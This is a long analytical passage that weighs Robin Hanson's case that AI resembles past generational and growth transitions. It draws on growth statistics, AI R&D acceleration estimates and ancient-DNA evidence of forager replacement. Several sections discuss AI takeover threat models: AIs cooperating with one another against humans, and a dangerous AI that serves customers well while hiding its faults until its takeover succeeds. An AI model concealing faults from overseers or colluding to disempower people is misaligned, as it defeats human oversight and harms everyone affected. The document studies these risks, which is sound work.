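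But the condition concerns technology, and it applies to humans as much as to machines. Humans may have failed it ever since they built large nuclear arsenals, and human descendants with far better tools would fail it too. Hanson can fairly call this a fear of powerful descendants in general. Still, nearly all the past generations in his record met the condition, so their history can't show how turnover goes when one generation is able to make its mistakes permanent.

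Byrnes replied that humans do good ethics by combining an ability to reason with social and moral instincts. If that combination can lead to good results in people, he argued, it can do so in an AI with human-like versions of both. Programmers might be able to adjust the instincts, for instance by weakening the desire for status. He meant a possible future AI that works through the same kinds of steps as a human brain, and he wouldn't trust language models in the same way.

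He also admitted that the odds might be worse with machines, since we at least know what humans are like, and developers might not understand what they were doing until it was too late. He expects one system to end up in charge whatever people do. He agreed that this would stake everything on a single irreversible step and defended his approach only as the least bad option.

Suppose that humans and human-like AIs both concluded, after a lot of thought, that they should be selfish but cooperate with other strong agents. The AIs would then cooperate with one another, and humans would lose out even though both had reached the same conclusion. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that AIs' close resemblance to us will protect us.

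Hanson responds to the worry about irreversible mistakes by arguing that people will see trouble coming. He thinks earlier growth transitions began gradually enough for someone watching the right figures to notice them. For AI, he would track how quickly machines take over jobs and deal with particular dangers once there were real systems to test. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast of a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster.

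A decade is long enough to notice a change and pass some laws, but it may not be long enough to reverse course, since by the time machines do most jobs people will depend on them for food and electricity. One opponent made a similar point to Hanson, using tigers as an example. A tiger species that noticed the Industrial Revolution would have had decades of warning, but it adapts through its genes, which takes far longer. People can respond much faster, though it's unclear whether they can respond fast enough.

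### Whether AIs would take one side

Hanson rejects the idea that humans and machines are two sides, each with its own interests, though talk of machines replacing humans suggests it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson's view. Clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, the commenter wrote, but they don't, because they have different aims and most of them don't think of themselves as members of a group called "clever people". In the same way, future conflicts might set some humans and AIs against other humans and AIs.

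If the commenter is right, many familiar stories of AI takeover wrongly treat all the AIs as a single agent. A machine that tried to seize power would have to defeat other machines as well as us. Hanson relies on this too. He expects enormous numbers of AIs of similar ability, with people using some to guard against others.

Someone replied to the commenter that this assumes many of the AIs are robustly aligned. If they aren't, they might still fail to unite, but the outcome for humans could be much the same.

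The history of farming supports this answer. Farmers never formed a single bloc against foragers and often quarreled with one another, but they still displaced most of the people who went on foraging. Each group of farmers only had to want more land and be able to take it. Rivalry within a stronger side protects the weaker side when some of the rivals have a reason to defend it, and foragers seldom had such allies.

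Another weakness of the comparison with clever people is that they have less clever parents, children and friends, so a war between the two groups would divide almost every family. They also grew up with the same schools, languages and laws as everyone else. AIs could have similar ties to us if developers and governments created them, but we can't take that for granted.

The discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* separates the assumptions more carefully. The usual argument for takeover starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI with almost any goal will seek it. One participant had objected that this argument proves too much, because humans also have goals and mostly don't try to subjugate everyone else.

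The reply was that a human agent might well try if it were unified, powerful enough and completely indifferent to other people's freedom and welfare, but that the outcome is hard to predict if the agent lacks either the unity or the complete indifference. The discussion also included the possibility that AIs would compromise with humans, since many social scientists think each side usually loses too much in a war for it to be worth fighting. That would help us only if we could make the AIs lose a lot in a war.

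So Hanson's side has a good reply to stories about a single rebellious machine, but a weaker one to the fear that many machines, each pursuing its own goals, would leave little room for humans.

### Garfinkel on who chooses the future

Garfinkel doubts that humanity has ever had the control over its future that people often fear losing to AI. He looks at growth transitions, where the changes were largest. Ten thousand years ago, nobody decided that farming should replace foraging, that complex states should arise, that slavery should become common, or that divisions between the sexes should grow stricter. Nobody really chose the modern world either. He thinks no generation gets to choose the future as long as groups compete strongly or societies drift at random, although a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence.

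So far Garfinkel's view resembles Hanson's. But he separates the question of whether people will have less freedom to choose the outcome of an AI transition than people had in earlier transitions from the question of whether the outcome will be worse. He thinks it could be much worse by our values than the coming of farming was by the values of hunter-gatherers, partly because AI systems need not share the leanings that biology gives human values.

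Hanson is right that our ancestors didn't control what came after them, and people who fear AI shouldn't imagine that they did. But that doesn't make the next transition safe, because surviving a few transitions that nobody steered tells us very little about a much faster one.

Garfinkel offers three clearer versions of the fear. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity might waste a rare chance to coordinate and take control of its future for the first time. He illustrates the difference between the first and the third with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have about as much control over the distant future as hunter-gatherers had, but far less control over their own lives.

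He adds that any of these could happen even if AI systems behaved roughly as their users intended. His example is the Baruch Plan, a proposal after the Second World War for international control of nuclear weapons, which failed for political reasons that better bomb design wouldn't have fixed. If he is right, alignment could succeed completely and people could still end up in a future they hate, as foragers may have done.

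Some readers wanted a stronger version of the third fear. One suggested that AI will take control one way or another, so shaping that change is humanity's first and last opportunity to take control itself. If so, Garfinkel's history of unchosen change would make the AI transition more important, because no later generation would get another chance. The reader accepted that this claim is less likely than the weaker one, that AI is one of several opportunities, but thought it important enough to guide most work on AI risk.

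Garfinkel also explains why evidence may not bring the two sides together. Climate scientists have tested models and records of past temperatures, while people studying AI risk have to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments and one example of evolution producing intelligent minds. With so little evidence, people's conclusions depend heavily on their initial estimates of the risk. Some start near even odds of disaster and want reasons to be less afraid, while Garfinkel and others start with low odds and want reasons to be more afraid. Someone who starts low will tend to agree with Hanson that critics must show why AI is different, while someone who starts high will tend to agree with Bensinger that Hanson must show why it is similar.

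### The claimed differences and Hanson's answers

| Claimed difference | Who asserts it | What Hanson answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Origin.** Developers choose what kind of machine to build, and parents don't design their children. | Bensinger; also Sutton, who welcomes the change | A descendant is anything that comes from us and resembles us. Being made of metal matters little. |
| **Values.** Machines could want things that no human generation has wanted. | A reader of the reposted comment; Garfinkel. Carlsmith doubts that fitting into the economy would prevent it. | Machines will fill roles that suit humans and learn from our culture. Human values will also move a long way. |
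| **Power gap.** Advanced AI could exceed humans by far more than the young have ever exceeded the old. | Chalmers | Descendants have always gained ability, and our civilisation is already vastly more capable than its distant ancestors. |
| **Speed.** AI could outrun any human response. | Yudkowsky; Byrnes | Growth has jumped before. The next jump should take about a decade, and human culture will speed up too. |
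| **Reversibility.** A generation with powerful enough technology could make its mistakes permanent. | The reader who replied to Byrnes | Trouble will show up gradually, and people learn to handle a technology by using it. |

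## What three earlier transitions can tell us about the next

Hanson forecasts a jump lasting about a decade, based on three growth transitions: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Generational turnover has happened thousands of times, but those cases don't show how quickly an economy can speed up.

### The growth figures

Hanson estimates that the world's foragers took about a million years to grow from ten thousand people to ten million. That is about ten doublings, or one every 100,000 years. The number of farmers doubled roughly every thousand years from about five thousand years ago until three hundred years ago. In the industrial era, world output has doubled roughly every fifteen years for the past century. If growth speeds up by a similar factor in the next era, Hanson expects the economy to double every few months or less.

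The farming figure holds up well. Estimates of world population five thousand years ago range from about 15 million to 45 million, and by 1700 it had reached roughly 600 million, so it doubled every 900 to 1,250 years. The foraging figure is closer to a guess, since nobody knows how many people were alive a million years ago. If there were 100,000 instead of 10,000, the doubling time would be 150,000 years.

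A doubling time of fifteen years looks too short for industry. It requires growth of 4.7 per cent a year, which the world economy reached in the boom after the Second World War. Growth since then has averaged nearer 3 or 3.5 per cent, and at that pace doubling takes 20 to 24 years. Hanson's series also switches from counting people to counting output. Counting people is reasonable for the farming era, because farmers' average income barely rose over the long run and a bigger economy mostly meant more farmers. But world population doubled only about every fifty years in the twentieth century, so measured by population, industry brought a twentyfold speed-up rather than a sixty-sevenfold one.

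Some economists instead fit a single curve to the whole record, assuming that larger populations have more ideas and so grow faster. On this view there are no separate transitions to count, but such curves have predicted faster growth over the last fifty years than actually occurred.

Hanson's round numbers are still good enough to show how much growth one person would live through in each era, in a life of sixty years:

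| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings in 60 years | Growth in 60 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 100,000 years | – | 0.0006 | 0.04 per cent |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 100 times | 0.06 | 4 per cent |
| Industry | 15 years | 67 times | 4 | 16-fold |
| Possible next era | 3 months | 60 times | 240 | a number with 73 digits |

No physical economy could grow by a 73-digit factor, so an era this fast would have to end within the lifetimes of most people who saw it begin. Hanson also expects this. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that another transition, to an even faster mode of growth, might plausibly follow within a year or two.

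Hanson suggests that an era may last for a limited number of doublings. By his figures, foraging had ten and farming just under five. Industry has had nearly seven in the last century, plus any we count from the two slower centuries before. He concludes that industry has already had more doublings than either earlier era, and that if the totals are at all comparable, a new era should start within a century or so. His numbers support the first claim for farming, but for foraging only if those two slower centuries added more than three doublings. Two completed eras, one with about twice as many doublings as the other, are also weak evidence for a rule. But if the rule holds, an economy that doubles every three months would go through five doublings in fifteen months and ten in two and a half years, which fits his guess about how soon another transition might follow.

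### Similar by which measure

The speed-ups in the table are 100, 67 and 60. By these ratios, the next growth transition would be slightly milder than the last two, so Hanson can fairly ask what is so special about it.

The transitions look less similar when measured by the number of doublings in a lifetime. That number rose by about 0.06 when farming arrived and by about 4 when industry did, and it would rise by 236 in the next transition. Both descriptions are correct, so whether the next transition would be "similar" to earlier ones depends on which one we use.

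Ratios are the natural choice for forecasting an economy, since growth multiplies what is already there. They are less suitable for forecasting how people would cope, because some human activities take about as long as they ever did. Raising and educating an adult takes around twenty years. In that time, a farming economy grew by about 1 per cent, an industrial economy more than doubles, and an economy that doubled every three months would do so eighty times. Hanson could point out that people adapted when industry pushed the doubling time below the length of a childhood. They did so by changing what schools taught once or twice in a generation, and it's hard to see what the equivalent would be with three-month doublings.

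### What chance alone would predict

Hanson asks why the next transition should differ from past ones more than they differed from each other. It might differ that much by chance, even if nothing about AI is special.

Suppose the three past growth transitions and the next one are interchangeable, meaning that before looking at them we have no more reason to expect one to be unusual than another. The next one then has a 1/4 probability of being the oddest of the four. On any single measure, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth, so it has a 1/2 probability of falling outside the range of the past three.

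Generational turnover has about four thousand past cases, so the newest would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being the most unusual and about a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling outside the range of the earlier ones. Hanson's question is therefore much harder for his critics to answer if machines are one more generation than if they bring one more growth transition.

Both calculations fail for anything with a trend. If growth is faster in every era, the newest era is certain to be the fastest. Likewise, people born in the twentieth century saw more economic change than nearly all of the four thousand generations before them. Since Hanson's argument relies on change speeding up, he can't also treat recent generations as typical in how much change they experience. Treating the speed-up factors as interchangeable is more plausible, since they show no clear trend. But this still assumes that the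 arrival of machine intelligence belongs in the same class as the arrival of farming and industry, which Hanson's critics deny.

### How far two numbers can take us

A common complaint about Hanson's method is that three data points can't predict a fourth without very wide error bars. The problem is even worse than that, because three eras give only two speed-up factors, 100 and 67.

To see how much worse, treat the two factors as independent draws from a lognormal distribution. This is a bell curve for the logarithm of a quantity, and it suits things that vary by multiplication. The natural logarithms of the factors are 4.61 and 4.20. Their average is 4.40, which corresponds to a speed-up of about 82, and their standard deviation is 0.29. Predicting a new draw means allowing for error in the average as well as for ordinary variation, so we multiply 0.29 by the square root of 1.5. We then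 multiply by 12.7, the standard allowance for 95 per cent confidence when two observations are all we have. (With plenty of data it would be about 2.)

The result is 4.40 plus or minus 4.46 in logarithms, which gives a 95 per cent prediction interval for the next speed-up from a factor of about 0.9 to 7,000. At the bottom of that range the economy would double every sixteen years, slightly slower than Hanson's figure for today. At the top it would double every nineteen hours. The middle half of the distribution runs only from about 57 to 116, or doubling times between seven weeks and three months. Hanson's "few months" is thus a sensible central guess, although the record rules out very few alternatives.

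Even this overstates what the record can support. The calculation assumes that there will be another growth transition, that it comes from the same distribution as the last two, and that Hanson's doubling times are exact. The doubling times are in fact rough, and the apparent regularity of the speed-ups depends on the two factors calculated from them happening to be close together. Small changes to the farming figure have large effects because it goes into both factors. If the farming economy doubled every 1,250 years, the factors become 80 and 83, and the interval shrinks to between 52 and 128. If instead the industrial economy doubles every 22 years, the factors become 100 and 45, and the interval stretches from about 0.01 to 400,000.

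### The dispute over extrapolating trends

Liron Shapira, who has long sided with Yudkowsky on AI risk, raises a more basic objection in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He can't see what rule of inference lets anyone draw conclusions about the next growth era from past ones.

Shapira gives the example of a 100-megaton nuclear bomb dropped on New York. The bomb would upset the world economy in minutes, far faster than any growth transition on record, but this plainly has no bearing on whether it would kill everyone on Earth. Shapira suspects that we only know the growth record is irrelevant because we have already worked out what the bomb would do. If so, our answer comes entirely from causal reasoning, and we accept extrapolation only when it happens to agree.

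He accepts one use for past cases, which is to correct a known bias in planning. People who plan a project in detail often say it will take a month when similar projects have taken a year. But he thinks science advances by finding causal models that explain more with less, and that similarity between past and future doesn't by itself support a prediction.

Hanson answered in the comments that critics who call his rates arbitrary "offer no other basis for estimating such rates". The reply was that some possible AIs have fairly simple designs and could plan a way to almost any outcome, so there is no reason to expect the first of them to take a long time to develop. On this view, we can learn something about an unprecedented future from basic computer science that we can't learn from historical trends.

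Hanson has the stronger argument in this exchange. We can't infer from a design's existence when someone will find it or how quickly the economy will change afterwards. A forecaster who rejects the growth record still needs another source for those estimates.

But Shapira is right to ask for a rule, and Hanson's remarks contain most of one. He says doubling times have stayed fairly steady because innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy. If so, the trend should hold as long as growth comes from many small improvements, and fail when a single event is large enough to shift total output. A bomb on New York is such an event, so Hanson can treat it as an exception without first working out the physics. Yudkowsky and Shapira think a self-improving AI would be another such event.

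So it matters how "lumpy" AI progress is, meaning how much of it arrives in a few big steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson pointed out that the few most-cited papers in every academic field account for a fairly small share of its citations, and that the performance of the best locomotives since about 1800 improved mostly in small jumps. AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go champion in 2016, looked to him like a lump, but no bigger than others in seventy years of computing.

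Hanson's explanation for steady growth covers the long stretches between transitions but fails for the transitions themselves, which he wants to extrapolate from. He allows that humans, farming and industry may each have come from a single underlying innovation, and he calls these innovations the three biggest in history. He replies that large parts of the world took off together each time, and that no tiny part suddenly wiped out the rest. By one rough count, though, each transition began in a small part of the world: the human transition with a few thousand people in part of East Africa, farming with under a million in Mesopotamia, and industry with a few million in Britain. The time each change took to spread protected everyone else for a while.

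The best argument for using reference classes is that detailed stories about unprecedented events tend to leave out obstacles nobody has thought of, while past cases include such obstacles. Physicists can predict what a bomb will do without consulting economic history because they have tested their theories on many bombs. Nobody has a tested theory of how AI transforms an economy, so it is reasonable to start from the few past cases we have, keep the error bars as wide as such a small sample requires, and revise the estimate quickly as new evidence arrives.

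Hanson's forecasts also show how much depends on the choice of reference class. In 2012 he concluded from the growth eras that a new era should start within a century or so. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that, judging by the history of AI research, human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. He compared the 2019 boom with earlier ones in the 1930s, the 1960s and the 1990s, when demonstrations had also amazed people. He thinks AI is the most likely cause of the next era, so the two forecasts are in tension, and the second now looks much too slow.

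### Chalmers on timing

Hanson answered Chalmers's mouse comparison by saying that our civilisation's capacity had grown as much in the last hundred thousand years as the gap between a mouse and a human, and that faster growth could match that gain within centuries. In his published reply, Chalmers granted that economic and cultural growth is more powerful than the slow rise in IQ scores. But he saw little reason to think it could produce such a gain within centuries, and he objected that Hanson "gives no argument for this enormous speed-up".

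At Hanson's growth rates, over the last hundred thousand years the world economy doubled about once in the forager era, nearly five times in the farming era and perhaps eight times in the industrial era, or about fourteen times in all. Another fourteen doublings would take 210 years at fifteen years each, or about three centuries at 22 years each. The same increase would therefore fit into the time Chalmers allowed even without a new growth era.

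The argument is weakest where it infers growth in intelligence from growth in economic output. Much of that economic growth came from more people, and from engines that do heavy work without thinking. Fourteen more doublings might produce a civilisation vastly better at solving problems, or one that makes a great deal more of everything but is only somewhat better at solving them. Chalmers therefore had reason to doubt that a richer world is more intelligent in the sense he meant.

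A new growth era would shorten the wait to about three and a half years, the time fourteen doublings take at three months each. But Hanson expects AI to start such an era. So on the fast version of his forecast, extending the trend is no longer an alternative to Chalmers's scenario, because it means predicting that something similar will happen soon after AI comes to dominate the economy.

### How fast AI is moving

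Both men were writing when there was little AI progress to measure, but now there is a good deal. The best-known measure is the time horizon, proposed by researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed it doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that models' research-related abilities were still improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

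A four-month doubling time for the length of tasks AI models can do is close to the doubling time Hanson predicts for the next economy, but the two aren't comparable. A model that can do a two-hour task isn't worth exactly twice as much as one that can do a one-hour task, and the world economy still takes decades to double. Rapid progress in one technology is not yet a growth transition. Hanson observed in 2012 that machines had been improving faster than people for centuries, and chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades without any jump in world growth.

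The trend itself looks fairly solid. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time might also change if METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, but the reanalysis couldn't test whether it had.

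There is more doubt about whether the measure reflects ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times what he found at OpenAI and 41 times what he found at Google. METR's own tests support this doubt. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for much of the work in the economy.

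Hanson seems to have been right that progress would be gradual, but wrong about its speed. A horizon that doubles every few months, across models from several companies, looks like a steady build-up rather than one decisive invention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's progress might seem to jump with its Mythos model if we look only at public models, but the jump disappears once the company's internal models are included.

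### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The test of a growth transition is whether the rate of progress itself rises. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 looking for such a rise, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

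The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

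By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report for one of its models, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google, and adds that AI is automating some parts of the research while humans remain involved. The following month, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI systems' help in building their successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because AI could be contributing a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed, or speeding up parts of the work while other parts limit the overall pace. Still, a lab where AI is a major factor and the overall pace hasn't changed is in a different position from one that has doubled its pace, and it isn't clear which is typical.

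Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling means more than it appears to. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. A model's capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times once the uncertainties are allowed for.
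2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the pace, the boost to labour may now have to be about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times. Cotra writes that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

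Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research fully, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Labs have gained a twofold speed-up from extra labour without running short of computing power for experiments. This counts against economists who expected a shortage to limit progress immediately, though it could still do so later. Davidson also raises the possibility that some methods work only at larger scales, in which case progress would have to wait for bigger computers, however clever the researchers were.

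A twofold acceleration is small beside the sixtyfold or hundredfold speed-ups in Hanson's record, but it took only a year or so. If the growth rate of the whole economy doubled every year, it would rise sixtyfold in about six years. At 1.4 times a year, METR's figure for all developers, the same rise would take about twelve years. The extremes of METR's range, 2.9 and 1.1, give about four years and forty-three years. There is no evidence that a one-off change at one company will repeat annually, let alone spread to farms and building sites. If it does both, the comparison suggests that Hanson's decade is about the right order of magnitude.

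### How much warning a decade would give

Hanson finds that decade reassuring because it "seems plenty of time" for the ordinary testing of big computer systems to reveal alignment problems. The figure comes from past transitions, each of which took less time than the old economy needed to double. Our economy doubles in fifteen years, so the pattern sets that as an upper limit for the next transition, but it is little guide to how much shorter the transition might be.

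Suppose the transition does take ten years, and that the growth rate rises by the same percentage each year until the economy doubles every three months. After two years the world economy would be growing by about 11 per cent a year, as fast as China's did in its boom years. After five it would be doubling every two years, so Hanson is right that people would have several years' notice. But of the nine to ten doublings over the decade, half would fall in the last twenty months. Testers who found a fault in year three might have years to fix it, but they would have only months if it first appeared in the much more capable systems of year nine.

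People also have to be able to see the faults. A commenter on Shapira's post objected that ordinary software is full of bugs, and that companies mostly fix the ones they can connect to lost revenue. Hanson replied that businesses track revenue in great detail and would quickly investigate if customers began to leave. The commenter answered that companies find it extremely hard to tell what caused a change in revenue, and didn't expect a dangerous AI to reduce revenue before its takeover had succeeded. Hanson's answer works for faults that annoy customers, but not for a system that serves them well while it has reason to.

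The AI evidence of 2026 also makes it hard to say when the decade starts. World growth hasn't jumped, so by Hanson's measure no growth transition has begun. But if METR is right, the pace of progress at one leading lab has already doubled, and most of the evidence for this isn't public. AI research could speed up a great deal inside a few companies before machines replace enough workers or build enough factories to change the growth figures. In that case, part of the time Hanson counts on for testing would pass before economic statistics showed any sign of a transition.

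## How the losers of past transitions fared

How useful a few years' warning would be depends on what usually happens to the side that loses power. Hanson's examples only partly support the reassuring reading of history, in which the young take over, the old draw their pensions, and everyone ends up richer. Workers leave retired people alone in generational turnover, but farmers displaced foragers in a growth transition. His critics add cases in which one society conquered another.

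### Foragers and farmers

The coming of farming was a growth transition, and its losers are easiest to trace in Europe, where geneticists have sampled many ancient skeletons. Farmers with roots in what is now western Turkey spread across the continent between about 6500 and 4000 BC. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) estimates that their spread replaced 70 to 100 per cent of the earlier ancestry in most regions. Hanson's rough estimate that about half of the farmers in a newly farmed region were locals who had taken up farming is therefore too high for most of Europe.

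In one of the starkest cases, Britain's foragers seem to have contributed little ancestry to the farmers who followed them. Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019) compared the DNA of six British foragers with that of 67 people from the later farming period. The later group had about 74 per cent farmer ancestry on average, and most of the rest seems to have come from foragers on the continent, whose descendants had mixed with farmers before those farmers crossed the Channel. They found early farmers with recent forager ancestors only in western Scotland, where two people from a cave had mixed ancestry going back only about four generations.

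Farmers had lived just across the water from Britain for a thousand years before farming began there. Yet *Ancient Genomes Indicate Population Replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* reports that the latest forager in its sample, a woman who died less than 500 years before then, had entirely local ancestry. Once farmers landed, they reached central England within about 60 to 390 years. Forager ancestry never recovered in Britain, though it did in several other parts of Europe. The paper treats the lack of mixing as strange, because foragers and farmers elsewhere had children together, and suggests that Britain may have had very few foragers left.

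Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, studied skeletons spanning 7,300 years. Foragers remained in Denmark for more than a millennium after farming reached central Europe, but farmers abruptly replaced them about 5,900 years ago. Some later farmers had ancestry from these foragers, but less than about 10 per cent. One man buried at Dragsholm had forager ancestry but a farmer's diet and grave goods, so he had evidently adopted the farmers' way of life. People like him contributed little ancestry to later generations, and the researchers do not know how the rest of the foragers disappeared.

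Foragers did much better in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse. Using DNA from 112 people, Olalde and colleagues found that about half of the local ancestry still came from foragers three thousand years after forager ancestry had dwindled in most of Europe. All 43 men they tested from the earlier farming period had Y chromosomes of a forager type, while 50 of 71 maternal lineages came from farmers. Farmer women had apparently joined forager communities, perhaps bringing their skills. The land suited fishing and hunting better than early farming, so locals could take up farming gradually and as they chose. Farming also spread slowly around the Baltic, with little or no ancestry from incoming farmers, according to *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers*.

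Where farmers and foragers did mix, they usually did so slowly. In *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion of Neolithic farmers*, Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025) simulated the spread of farming from Turkey into central Europe and compared the results with 67 ancient genomes. In the best-fitting simulation, there was almost no mixing when farmers first arrived, and the rate then rose for about 70 generations, or 1,750 years, though that figure is very uncertain, with a range of 2 to 136 generations. They also estimate that farmers were about five times as numerous as foragers and that the two groups competed for only about a fifth of their resources. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* reports foragers with no farmer ancestry as late as 4300 BC.

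In much of Europe, a forager could grow old without seeing farmers take over. The losers were family lines that dwindled over centuries, and many people in them may have lived much as their grandparents had. That is some comfort about farming, but not about a transition that would happen within a single lifetime.

The farmers' success did not protect them permanently. After about 2500 BC, newcomers from the continent replaced 90 to 100 per cent of the farmers' ancestry in Britain. Both groups already farmed, so the cause was migration or conquest rather than a growth transition. Denmark's first farmers lasted about a thousand years before people with ancestry from the eastern steppe replaced most of them.

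### What lost ancestry says about violence

DNA can show whose descendants survived, but not why. A people can vanish from the genetic record because invaders killed them, they caught new diseases, they lost their best land, or their neighbours had more children.

The last of these can reduce a group to a small minority without any killing. Suppose a region starts with equal numbers of foragers and farmers who never mix, and the foragers' numbers hold steady while the farmers' grow by half a per cent a year. Foragers then make up less than 8 per cent of the population after 500 years and less than 1 per cent after a thousand. A geneticist studying the bones would see a near-total replacement, even if no forager had died violently.

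Early farmers could be violent. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* (Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) presents data on the remains of 2,363 people from six countries. On average, about 11 per cent had skull injuries, and about 3 per cent had injuries that had not healed by the time they died. The true share of people injured was higher, since many wounds never touch bone. A crude estimate for earlier foragers is that 2.3 per cent had skull injuries, but their remains are so fragmentary that the two figures can't readily be compared.

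But most of these bones come from farming communities, and much of the violence was probably between farmers. The mass graves cluster in central Europe, among the earliest farmers there. Archaeologists have found none in Britain from this period, although the replacement there was nearly complete. *Large-scale violence in Late Neolithic Western Europe based on expanded skeletal evidence* reports that 23.1 per cent of 338 people at one rock shelter in Spain had injuries from violence, but those people died about two thousand years after farming reached the region.

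There is no good evidence that farmers set out to exterminate foragers in Europe, but there is little evidence against it either. British foragers left so few bones that a massacre could easily have gone unrecorded. The cause of the foragers' disappearance may matter less than it seems for the comparison with machines. A people who lose their land to busier neighbours can disappear without anyone wishing them harm, which is close to what Muehlhauser and Salamon feared from machines.

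### Landowners and workers in the industrial age

Industrialisation was another growth transition, but it set people against others in their own country as well as foreigners. It also lasted through several rounds of generational turnover.

Britain's landowners lost power slowly and comfortably. Around 1880 they still made up about half of the country's richest people, and some had grown richer from the coal under their fields or the towns that spread across them. Cheap grain from America then cut their rents, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block laws indefinitely. Many families sold their estates, though few went hungry.

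Japan's samurai lost their privileges faster. In 1876 the government banned most of them from wearing swords in public and converted their hereditary stipends into bonds, which inflation soon eroded. An armed revolt failed the following year. Many samurai families became poor, while others supplied the new state with officials, teachers and army officers.

Some elites did far worse. Russian landowners lost their estates in the revolution of 1917, and many died in the civil war that followed. During land reform around 1950, China's Communists killed perhaps a million or more people they classed as landlords. Both countries were still mostly agricultural, so these losses came more from political revolution than from industrialization. But they show that belonging to the same nation as the rising side doesn't guarantee mercy.

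Workers whose skills lost their value had less to fall back on. Britain had roughly 240,000 hand-loom cotton weavers in the 1820s. Their earnings had more than halved since the start of the century, partly because so many people had entered the trade, and power looms then eliminated the trade within about forty years. The authorities sent soldiers against textile workers who smashed machines, and hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813. By a common estimate, output per worker in Britain rose by nearly half between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about an eighth.

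The weavers' great-grandchildren lived much better than the weavers had, so the reassuring reading of industrialization is right over a century, but it is often wrong over a working life. Someone who is forty when a transition begins will not live to see gains that take a century to arrive.

### Peoples conquered by industrial powers

Industrial countries treated outsiders much more harshly than the losers among their own people. After the United States took California in the late 1840s, disease, hunger and killings, some by militias the state paid, reduced the Native population there from about 150,000 to about 30,000 in roughly 25 years. Between 1904 and 1908, German forces killed most of the Herero people in what is now Namibia. Famines killed millions in India under British rule, though the overall population kept growing.

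These were conquests, though a growth transition gave the conquerors much of their advantage. The difference between California and India probably had a lot to do with what the newcomers wanted. Settlers in California wanted land and had limited use for the people on it, whereas the British in India wanted taxes, trade and labour, and needed Indians to supply them.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues from colonial history against Hanson's hope that competition among AIs would protect people. European powers fought each other constantly, yet managed to divide much of the world between them. Kokotajlo imagines a "Hansonian prophet" in a Native American tribe who tells his people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power that keeps the peace among Europeans, and writes that this prophet "would have been disastrously wrong". The argument appears in a comment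 in the forum discussion *Linkpost: Robin Hanson, Why Not Wait on AI Risk?*, attributed here to Kokotajlo because the commenter refers to Kokotajlo's scenario "What 2026 looks like" as his own.

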